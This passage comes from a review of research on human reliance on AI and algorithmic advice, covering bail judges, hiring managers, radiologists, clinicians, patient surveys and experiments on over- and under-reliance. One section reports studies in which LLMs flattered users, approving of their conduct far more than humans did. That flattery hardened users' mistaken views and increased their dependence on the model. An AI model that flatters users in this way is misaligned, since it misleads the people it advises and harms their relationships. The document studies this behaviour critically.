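Most of these differences are at least as large as the average reluctance. They can't simply be added together, because a single study might be old, compare AI with an expert and offer no reward for accuracy. But they show that the overall average depends heavily on which studies researchers chose to run.

The averages probably overstate people's reluctance to take advice from AI. Of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes, 153 involved AI that carried out decisions itself, which people accepted less readily than AI that only advised. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average for AI with limited autonomy was −0.05, not significantly different from zero. The 83 articles that Qin and colleagues pooled cover automated job interviews, self-driving cars and news written by machines, and only 10 have "advice"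 or "advisor" in their titles.

Hypothetical choices are a further problem, though it is less clear which way they affect the results. Only 7 of Li and colleagues' effect sizes came from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their comparisons only weakly support this. Aversion was slightly lower when participants had incentives, but slightly higher in field studies (−0.25) than in other studies (−0.21). Neither difference was statistically significant.

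In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, responses favored the human more strongly when each participant responded to both the human and the AI (an average of −0.38) than when different participants responded to each (−0.19). Qin and colleagues also found a weaker preference for AI when participants responded to both. Many experiments that change only the source label use separate groups, so they may underestimate how strongly people prefer a human when both are available, as when a patient can consult a doctor and a chatbot.

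### Comparison with human experts

The clearest result in Zehnle and colleagues' data for advice from professionals is that the average effect size was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not. People therefore seem to rank AI below experts and about level with other humans, as the older experiments with expert labels suggested. This evidence is much broader than those experiments, since 355 of the 440 effect sizes (81%) compared AI with an expert.

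If participants knew how well each source performed, expected accuracy alone can't explain why they preferred the human expert. In the 102 effect sizes where the AI and the human performed equally well, the average was still −0.23. When the AI performed better, the average was −0.11, which is not significantly different from zero.

Studies can measure how people respond to an expert without measuring how much weight they give the expert's advice. Only 67 of the 440 effect sizes (15%) came from studies that measured behaviour, so at most 15% measured the weight given to a human expert's advice, and the true share is probably much lower. About 90% of the effect sizes came from studies that presented the source only in text, so most participants read about an expert rather than meeting one. Bailey and colleagues pooled measurements of the weight of advice itself, but mostly for human advisors.

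Qin and colleagues' list of articles includes Promberger and Baron's experiment on imagined surgery, but not the stock price experiment by Önkal and colleagues, which did measure how far people moved toward an expert's advice.

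## Deployed systems and opinion surveys

Participants in an experiment rarely lose anything by taking bad advice, but a judge who releases a dangerous defendant or a radiologist who misses a tumour may be held responsible. Professionals also use the same system for months or years, which gives them time to form habits. Records from courts, companies and hospitals show what people do with algorithmic advice under these conditions. However, the court and hiring records involve simple scoring systems, which are closer to Meehl's formulas than to a chatbot.

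### Why overrides are hard to evaluate

When a judge releases a defendant whom a risk score recommended detaining until trial, the judge may have information that the score doesn't include, such as that the defendant has just started treatment for addiction, or may have made a mistake. Counting how often judges override the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Checking what happened next helps only partly, because people usually see the outcome of only the option they chose. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether he misses a hearing or gets arrested again, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. The record therefore shows the mistakes of judges who are too lenient but not of those who are too harsh. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

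### Bail judges and risk scores

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. An algorithm calculated the scores by adding up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. The judge also saw information that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's housing situation or an official's concerns about mental illness.

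The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

To learn whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. This comparison separates skill from leniency, because a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm would at her release rate.

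However, judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so the data couldn't show whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges, who faced similar defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random. For example, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% might see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see it from 16%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group, including people whom some judges detained. Without this step, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

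The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. The judges differed in how they used private information. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed them, the better judges placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the worse ones placed more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

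These results are good evidence that most of the judges under-relied on the algorithm. They depend on the extended line being accurate and on judges caring only about misconduct. However, the law in this city requires judges to consider only misconduct, and the results were similar with other ways of extending the line and other definitions of misconduct. A policy of letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be hard to base on these results, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges are best.

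Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them if they make a mistake. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes.

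Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The weight that professionals give advice therefore seems to depend partly on who will get the blame. Most laboratory experiments leave out blame.

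### Managers and hiring tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

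The companies mainly wanted workers who would stay, since half of those who left did so within 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, so the ratings contained useful information. But managers often overruled the ratings, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

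Nobody could observe how the rejected green applicants would have done, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with each other. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even when the managers had chosen from similar applicants. These workers should have done better if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed. At the companies that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that higher productivity made up for the shorter stays.

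The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If all the green applicants turn a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the manager appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location and accounting for differences in their applicants. The comparison also doesn't show which exceptions were mistakes. A manager who made 10 good exceptions and 20 bad ones would still have worse hires on average.

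Managers and bail judges made the same kind of mistake in very different jobs, and both studies compared their decisions with outcomes that mattered. This is stronger evidence of under-reliance than a low weight of advice in an experiment where participants know almost nothing about the advisor. The judges and managers had used these tools repeatedly, but they may not have received clear feedback on their overrides.

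### Radiologists in three departments

Advice from an AI system may also have little effect because professionals have no practical way to check it. Over ten months of 2019, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital making more than 1,000 diagnoses, some with AI and some without. When radiologists used AI, they formed their own opinion and then clicked to see the system's result. The result often differed from their opinion and never came with an explanation.

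Radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account. They re-examined each disputed spot by zooming in, changing the contrast and comparing it with older scans. In one case, the AI marked three spots that the radiologist had not. After checking them, he accepted two and rejected the third. Re-examining spots took extra time, but the radiologists thought it was worth it and felt more certain of their final diagnosis.

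Radiologists in the departments that diagnosed breast cancer and assessed children's bone age mostly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection. Lebovitz and colleagues call both responses "unengaged", but ignoring the results risks under-reliance, while accepting them without much reflection risks over-reliance.

Attitudes to AI don't seem to explain the difference, because they were similar across the three departments. The type of image may matter more. A CT scan of the lungs contains many layers that a radiologist can examine from several angles, while an X-ray of a child's hand offers much less to check. But the study compared only three departments in one hospital, and they differed in other ways too. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists used the AI rather than whether their final diagnoses were right, so the study can't show that engaging with the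 AI led to better care.

According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds human performance in radiology. But in the RSNA press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Eric Topol propose giving AI systems and radiologists separate roles instead of having them work on the same judgement.

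### Investment advice at a savings bank

In a field experiment, researchers can observe real customers and still control who receives which advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports one run with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model to give advice on these investments. They also produced a second version of the advice, which bankers finalized after seeing the model's. The bankers changed the advice substantially but did not make it worse on average.

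The researchers next approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and then made a final decision. Chance determined which advice they received:

- the model's advice, labelled as coming from an AI;
- the bankers' version, labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI;
- the bankers' version, labelled as coming from a human.

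Customers followed joint advice from bankers and AI more closely than advice from AI alone, especially for riskier investments, and following it left them better off. They followed the bankers' version about equally whether or not the label mentioned AI. This suggests that they valued the banker's involvement rather than the combination of banker and AI. A further online experiment supported this explanation. People had more emotional trust in advice that involved a human, but there was no evidence that they followed it because they thought it was better.

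The AI's advice and the joint advice differed in content as well as label, because the bankers had changed the advice. Customers may have followed the bankers' version partly because it was closer to what they already wanted to do. Only the comparison between the two labels on the bankers' version isolates the label's effect, because the advice is the same.

Even so, the experiment is a rare comparison of AI advice with a real professional's advice on a decision about real money. An earlier report on the same project, *Is Human-AI Advice Better than Human or AI Advice?* (2022), also found that customers were more likely to follow a banker's advice than a machine's. This fits the pooled finding that people rank AI below human experts, but differs from the medical experiment by Reis and colleagues, in which adding a doctor did not make AI answers seem more reliable. A banker's involvement may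 have been more reassuring because the bank's customers had to decide what to do with their money, whereas Reis and colleagues asked people to rate general medical answers.

### How clinicians use AI

A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 covered about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. All of them used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The clinicians asked about 270 million questions, an average of about 285 each.

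In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023 (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that early-career physicians used OpenEvidence the most relative to their numbers.

Physicians asked about treatment more often than diagnosis (33.1% of questions versus 13.9%). The French article *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or exam questions instead. Most of the trials with planted errors and written cases have the same limitation, so they provide little evidence on whether doctors can recognise bad advice about which drug to prescribe.

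Between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty. It is sensible for clinicians to rely more on advice outside their field, but they are also least able to notice a mistake there. The share was highest in emergency medicine, but that figure may be somewhat misleading, because an emergency doctor's question about a heart attack might count as cardiology even though treating heart attacks is part of the job.

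The study did not measure whether the answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or whether patients benefited. About 90% of users returned from one month to the next, which suggests they found the answers useful, but people also return to sources that are convenient or agree with them. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform.

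### What patients tell pollsters

Surveys differ widely on how patients feel about AI in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2026, 60% of US adults said they would feel uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). Pew recruits its panel at random to represent the whole country (Pasquini, *Methodology*, 2026), so the respondents are unlikely to be only people with strong views about AI.

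Two weeks later, a Gallup survey found that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to their healthcare decisions as long as humans keep oversight (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). This seemed to contradict the earlier finding.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. A doctor who "relied on" AI may sound like one who has stopped thinking, while human oversight implies that the doctor can still reject what the AI recommends. In the pooled experiments, people similarly accepted AI that advises more readily than AI that acts on its own. But wording may not explain everything. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which only about one in four Americans said they were comfortable with their doctor using AI, although "using" sounds milder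 than "relying on". If that survey offered a neutral answer, many of the others may have been unsure rather than uncomfortable.

News reports also differ in how they describe Gallup's comparison of patients with doctors. According to Thompson's headline, patients are more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven decisions. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, says that patients are more open to them than providers assume. The second claim doesn't imply the first, because a doctor could be comfortable with AI and still expect patients to dislike it. The figures in Yesil (2026), *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, fit Vaidya's version. Yesil reports that 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 percentage points below patients' actual openness. These figures don't show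 whether patients trust AI more than doctors do.

In another Pew survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used in their care, as Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*. Gleeson (2026) reports in *53% of US adults feel they have no say* that 53% felt they had "not too much" or no control over the use of AI in their care. Doctors may be reluctant to disclose that they use AI, since people in experiments rated doctors who used it as less competent and trustworthy.

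None of these questions measures whose advice people would follow if their doctor and an AI disagreed. People who are uneasy about AI in general may still follow its recommendation when it explains a symptom their doctor dismissed, while others may be comfortable with AI only because they expect the doctor to overrule it.

### Whether AI is better informed than doctors

Whether to trust AI advice over a doctor's became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. At a summit in Washington in late September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell reports that Kennedy argued an AI can read a patient's thousand-page record, while a doctor with six minutes for a visit can't. Felipe Millon of OpenAI told the audience that not getting a second opinion from AI was already medical malpractice.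 OpenAI and Anthropic were among the event's sponsors.

Six physician groups, including the AMA, responded within days in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). They said that AI has great potential, but that portraying it as inherently better informed than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They argued that physicians ask questions, understand each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they provide.

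In September, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to provide better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than physicians do, with or without AI. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they reviewed were simulations rather than blinded experiments.

AI can do very well when the relevant facts are already in writing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it scored at least as high alone as physicians did with its help. Kennedy's argument about long records is therefore plausible. But someone has to collect those facts, and a patient may reveal something in the examination room that never reaches the record. The physicians' statement is persuasive about this private information, but it doesn't show that physicians use it well. Most of the bail judges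 also had private information, and it made their decisions worse.

The claim about malpractice is weaker. Richard Anderson, who runs a malpractice insurer, told an interviewer that a doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms a patient has by definition violated the standard of care. If the advice works, nobody sues, but the doctor gains no legal benefit. Doctors therefore have a reason to reject AI advice that departs from normal practice, even when they think it is right. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, which would change that incentive.

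### What records and surveys leave out

The studies of judges, managers and radiologists did not include equivalent advice from a human, so they can show that people use an algorithm badly, but not that people are averse to algorithms. Court and hiring records also don't include what decision-makers thought before they saw the recommendation, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Surveys can measure the views of a whole population, which experiments with volunteers usually can't, and repeating the same question can show whether those views are changing. But a question about comfort does not measure how much weight people give advice, and a small change in wording can affect the results more than a real change in opinion.

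A hospital could fill much of the gap by recording a doctor's first diagnosis, the advice from an AI and from a colleague, the final decision and what happened to the patient. To separate the effect of the source from the quality of the advice, it would also have to randomize whose advice the doctor saw, or saw first. Even then, it would not know what would have happened under the treatment the doctor rejected, unless other doctors chose differently for similar patients.

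## Experiments on the causes of over-reliance and under-reliance

Bail judges often overrode good recommendations, while doctors in several trials followed mistakes that researchers had planted in AI advice. To find out why these errors happen, researchers can change one factor and keep everything else the same. Few of these experiments also compare AI with a human advisor, which is necessary to learn whether a cause is specific to AI.

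### Feeling unique and wanting control

Many patients think their own case is unusual. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argue in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that this makes them resist medical AI because they expect it to treat them like an average patient. The researchers call this worry "uniqueness neglect". People who considered themselves more unusual resisted AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants chose care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

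The result for choosing on someone else's behalf suggests that people don't simply think computers are bad at medicine, because then they should have rejected AI for others too. The experiments also compared AI with human providers directly, so this cause seems specific to AI. It may be weaker for chatbots, which can consider any detail a patient types in, than for a formula that uses only five inputs.

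People may also reject an algorithm because using it means giving up control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. People chose the algorithm much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference, so people seem to want some control rather than a lot of it. A tight limit also protects accuracy, because people who can change a forecast by only a few points can't make it much worse.

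These experiments didn't include a human forecaster whose numbers participants had to accept unchanged. Many people would presumably dislike having to do that too, so the desire for control may have little to do with AI. Letting people adjust the advice is also a less relevant remedy for chatbots, since people can already edit or ignore what they suggest.

### Overrating one's own skill

People who overrate themselves see less reason to accept help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people who answered difficult multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

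Participants who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less than those who estimated accurately. This fits the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves because they can't recognise their own mistakes. But the researchers couldn't assign overconfidence at random, and the scores were for answers given after the AI's advice. Under-reliance could therefore cause some of the apparent overconfidence, since someone who rejected correct advice would score lower and might then look overconfident.

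A tutorial provided a better test because it was randomly assigned. Participants answered four practice questions, then saw the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. Afterward, overconfident participants judged their own scores more accurately, but their use of the AI improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Participants who had underestimated themselves used the AI significantly worse after the tutorial.

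He et al. suggest that the second group came to think they were better than the AI. The practice questions may have contributed, since the AI got half of them wrong, compared with a third of the other questions. People need to judge both the AI and themselves accurately, and a tutorial can improve one judgment while making the other worse.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people doing fact-checking responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was and less because they doubted the AI. Overconfidence also explains part of why people discount advice from humans, so a person who ignores an AI may have no particular objection to AI.

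In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues that He and colleagues describe, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an intelligent assistant more than other people did, but relied on it less. This lower reliance is easy to miss in a survey about trust.

### What colleagues think

Professionals may avoid good advice because asking for it makes them look less competent. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins read about a doctor who prescribed a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in every version, but the doctor's use of AI varied. The clinicians rated the doctor from 1 to 7.

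| How the doctor decided | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered the skill rating by 2.14 points. Describing it as a check recovered a little over half of that loss. Yet the same clinicians rated AI slightly favourably on average (4.30) for making clinical assessments more accurate, and rated a version customised for their institution higher (4.96). They seem to have thought the tool was useful but that a good doctor shouldn't need it.

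This penalty may not be specific to AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought advice also seemed less competent, even when the advice improved their decisions. A fourth version of the story, in which the doctor consulted a colleague, would have shown whether the penalty is larger for consulting AI.

The experiment also measured opinions of a fictional doctor, not whether real doctors avoid AI to protect their reputations. Hundreds of thousands of US clinicians now use OpenEvidence, so the penalty doesn't stop all of them. It might instead encourage them to use AI privately. The participating clinicians answered in August and September 2024, and their opinions may have softened since then as AI became more common at work.

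### How well remedies for aversion work

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who received one of these interventions has about a 56% chance of responding more favourably to the algorithm than a random person who didn't.

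Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, equivalent to about 65%. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend more research on two promising remedies of this kind: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task as more objective. The second resembles the experiment by Castelo and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm after reading that stock prices depend on numerical indicators.

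However, making people less averse to algorithms helps only if the algorithm deserves more weight than they give it. Telling people thousands of others found a tool useful would probably increase their reliance on a bad tool too. In an experiment where the algorithm is always better than the participants, a remedy that improves their judgement looks the same as one that makes them less critical.

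### Flattery

Advice can also mislead people without changing their minds. Someone who holds a wrong opinion and hears an advisor agree with it may become more certain of it and act on it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 LLMs approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the LLMs approved 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the LLMs approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

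Three experiments tested how this approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where, unknown to them, Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an LLM that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed average ratings on a seven-point scale.

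| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied writing style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied source label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The second experiment tested whether flattery works differently when it comes from an AI. Some participants were told that another person had written the reply, and others that an AI had written the same words. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it as better when they thought a person had written it, but the label had no significant effect on how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The approving reply affected them about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person.

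People are therefore generally susceptible to flattery, but they are likely to get more of it from a chatbot than from a human advisor. ChatGPT-5.5 was also much more sycophantic than the human advisors in the donation experiment, so the difference isn't limited to the older LLMs in this study.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants who felt more strongly that they were right may have been right. The imagined conflicts avoid this second problem if one accepts the Reddit readers' verdicts.

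Users are unlikely to correct the problem by choosing better advisors. In the live chats, people trusted the sycophantic LLM more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some also described sycophantic LLMs as "objective" or "honest". Price and Stone found a similar problem with human financial advisors, whose clients tended to prefer overconfident forecasts.

### Agreement and confidence

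An AI that agrees with people can make them overconfident even if it doesn't flatter them. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation, then chose and rated again. The researchers set the recommendation to agree with each participant's first choice in half of the cases, whatever that choice was.

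Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points, while disagreement lowered it by 0.09. Whether the voice sounded human or machine-like did not significantly affect either result.

The researchers interpret the uneven change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement, but this isn't always true when the person can change their answer.

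Suppose someone gives their own diagnosis a 50% chance and each of two alternatives 25%. The AI is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to choose either wrong diagnosis. If the AI agrees with the person, the probability of their diagnosis rises to 82%. If the AI picks one of the alternatives, the probability of that alternative rises to 61% and that of the person's own diagnosis falls to 26%. A perfectly rational person would then switch and be more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

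In the experiment, participants who switched to the AI's diagnosis became slightly more confident (+0.24), while those who kept their own became less confident (−0.36). The average change of −0.09 combines both groups, so it is weak evidence of bias. The fall of 0.36 is better evidence, but the participants who kept their diagnosis may have had stronger reasons for it. The sample was also young and recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts.

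The asymmetry doesn't seem specific to AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could bet on their own judgements, and a human partner's agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. They also describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When an AI repeated a pathologist's wrong estimate, the pathologist became more attached to it. Two professionals who make the same mistake could presumably reassure each other in the same way.

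### Confidence after receiving help

Receiving advice can raise people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. ChatGPT had written advice for each event, but the researchers had removed an important step from it. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received it.

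In the second study, people who received advice were more confident afterward in both the AI and themselves. The comparison included everyone who received advice, even those who ignored it, so the result isn't just because people who like AI use it more. Still, confidence rose most among people whose plans closely resembled the advice, and people who saw no advice could only guess how good it would have been.

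Some of the extra confidence was probably deserved, because people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But they didn't check the advice thoroughly and left out important information. A long plan can look complete to someone who hasn't thought independently about what it should contain.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a similar result from experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on logic questions like those in the US law school admission test. In the first experiment, access to an LLM raised participants' scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. If people take credit for the AI's help, they could later under-rely on it because they expect to do just as well without it.

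### Saving effort

Checking advice takes more effort than accepting it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

These prompts reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The prompts most helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. They may therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to accept advice without thinking.

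Requiring people to answer before seeing the advice gave no clear benefit in the medical experiments that tested it. People can also give a careless first answer, especially if they know that help is coming. A prompt that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice, so its value depends on which effect is larger.

The effect of time is also mixed. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people in one experiment were more likely to disagree with wrong AI predictions when they had 25 seconds instead of 10. But time pressure made the pathologists less likely to become attached to an error that the AI had repeated. Perhaps extra time helps people find reasons against advice they doubt and for advice they already like.

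Trust in AI seems to affect how much effort people make. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they used AI at work. Those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Self-confidence may therefore protect people from bad advice even though it makes them miss good advice. However, the workers judged their own thinking, and a survey can't establish whether their attitudes or their thinking habits came first.

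None of these experiments compared AI with a human advisor. People can be just as lazy about checking a colleague's work, but they are tempted more often with a chatbot because it answers immediately and they can ask it without bothering anyone.

### One weight for good and bad advice

The causes described so far mostly push people in one direction. A person can also over-rely on some advice and under-rely on other advice by giving all of it roughly the same weight. Suppose a judge has a typical error of 10 and always gives advice a weight of 0.4, close to the average of 0.39 in the pooled studies. One advisor has a typical error of 5 and the other 20. If everyone's errors are independent, the formula for the best weight gives these results.

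| Advisor | Best weight | Judge's error at the best weight | Judge's error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (typical error of 5) | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Weak (typical error of 20) | 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

The judge under-relies on the strong advisor and over-relies on the weak one. With the weak advisor, the judge does no better than if they had ignored the advice, even though it contains useful information. No other constant weight solves the problem. If the judge hears from the two advisors equally often, the best single weight is 0.32, which gives a typical error of 8.2 across all questions. Using the right weight for each advisor would reduce the error to 7.1.

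A constant weight performs worse when the judge's and advisors' errors overlap. If the judge's errors correlate at 0.5 with each advisor's, the best weight is 1 for the strong advisor and 0 for the weak one. With a constant weight of 0.4, the judge's error is 7.2 after advice from the strong advisor, whose own error is only 5. After advice from the weak advisor it is 12.2, which is worse than with no advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical model of when AI help improves decisions. One of its two main forces is how much the AI's information adds to what the person already knows. The model also covers correlation neglect, the treatment of overlapping opinions as if they were independent.

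A single advisor can also deserve different weights on different questions. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) had people predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected participants to use "naive advice weighting," averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight whether or not they had such information.

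Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, a shop manager predicts 160 because a school has just ordered 60 extra units. For the second, the manager predicts 130 on a hunch. A manager who always averages the two predictions ends with 130 and 115. The manager would do better to add the school's order to the algorithm's prediction for the first product, giving 160, and to accept the algorithm's 100 for the second. Averaging gives the algorithm too much weight for the first product and too little for the second.

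Participants were biased toward naive weighting, which increased their prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which information the algorithm used, but not how it turned that information into a prediction. People got better at deciding when to depart from the algorithm, and their errors fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced errors by 34%.

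The bias probably isn't specific to algorithms, because people also adjust their weights too little when human advisors differ in quality. In the pooled studies, the average weight was only 16 percentage points higher for advisors described as good than for those described as poor. The best weights in the example above differ by 60 points.

Giving good and bad advice weights that are too similar could also help explain why people and AI often do worse together than one of them would alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two. One alternative is to divide the cases between them. Agarwal and colleagues find that it works best to let the AI decide when it is confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Almost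 all of the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the prediction.

### Whether explanations help

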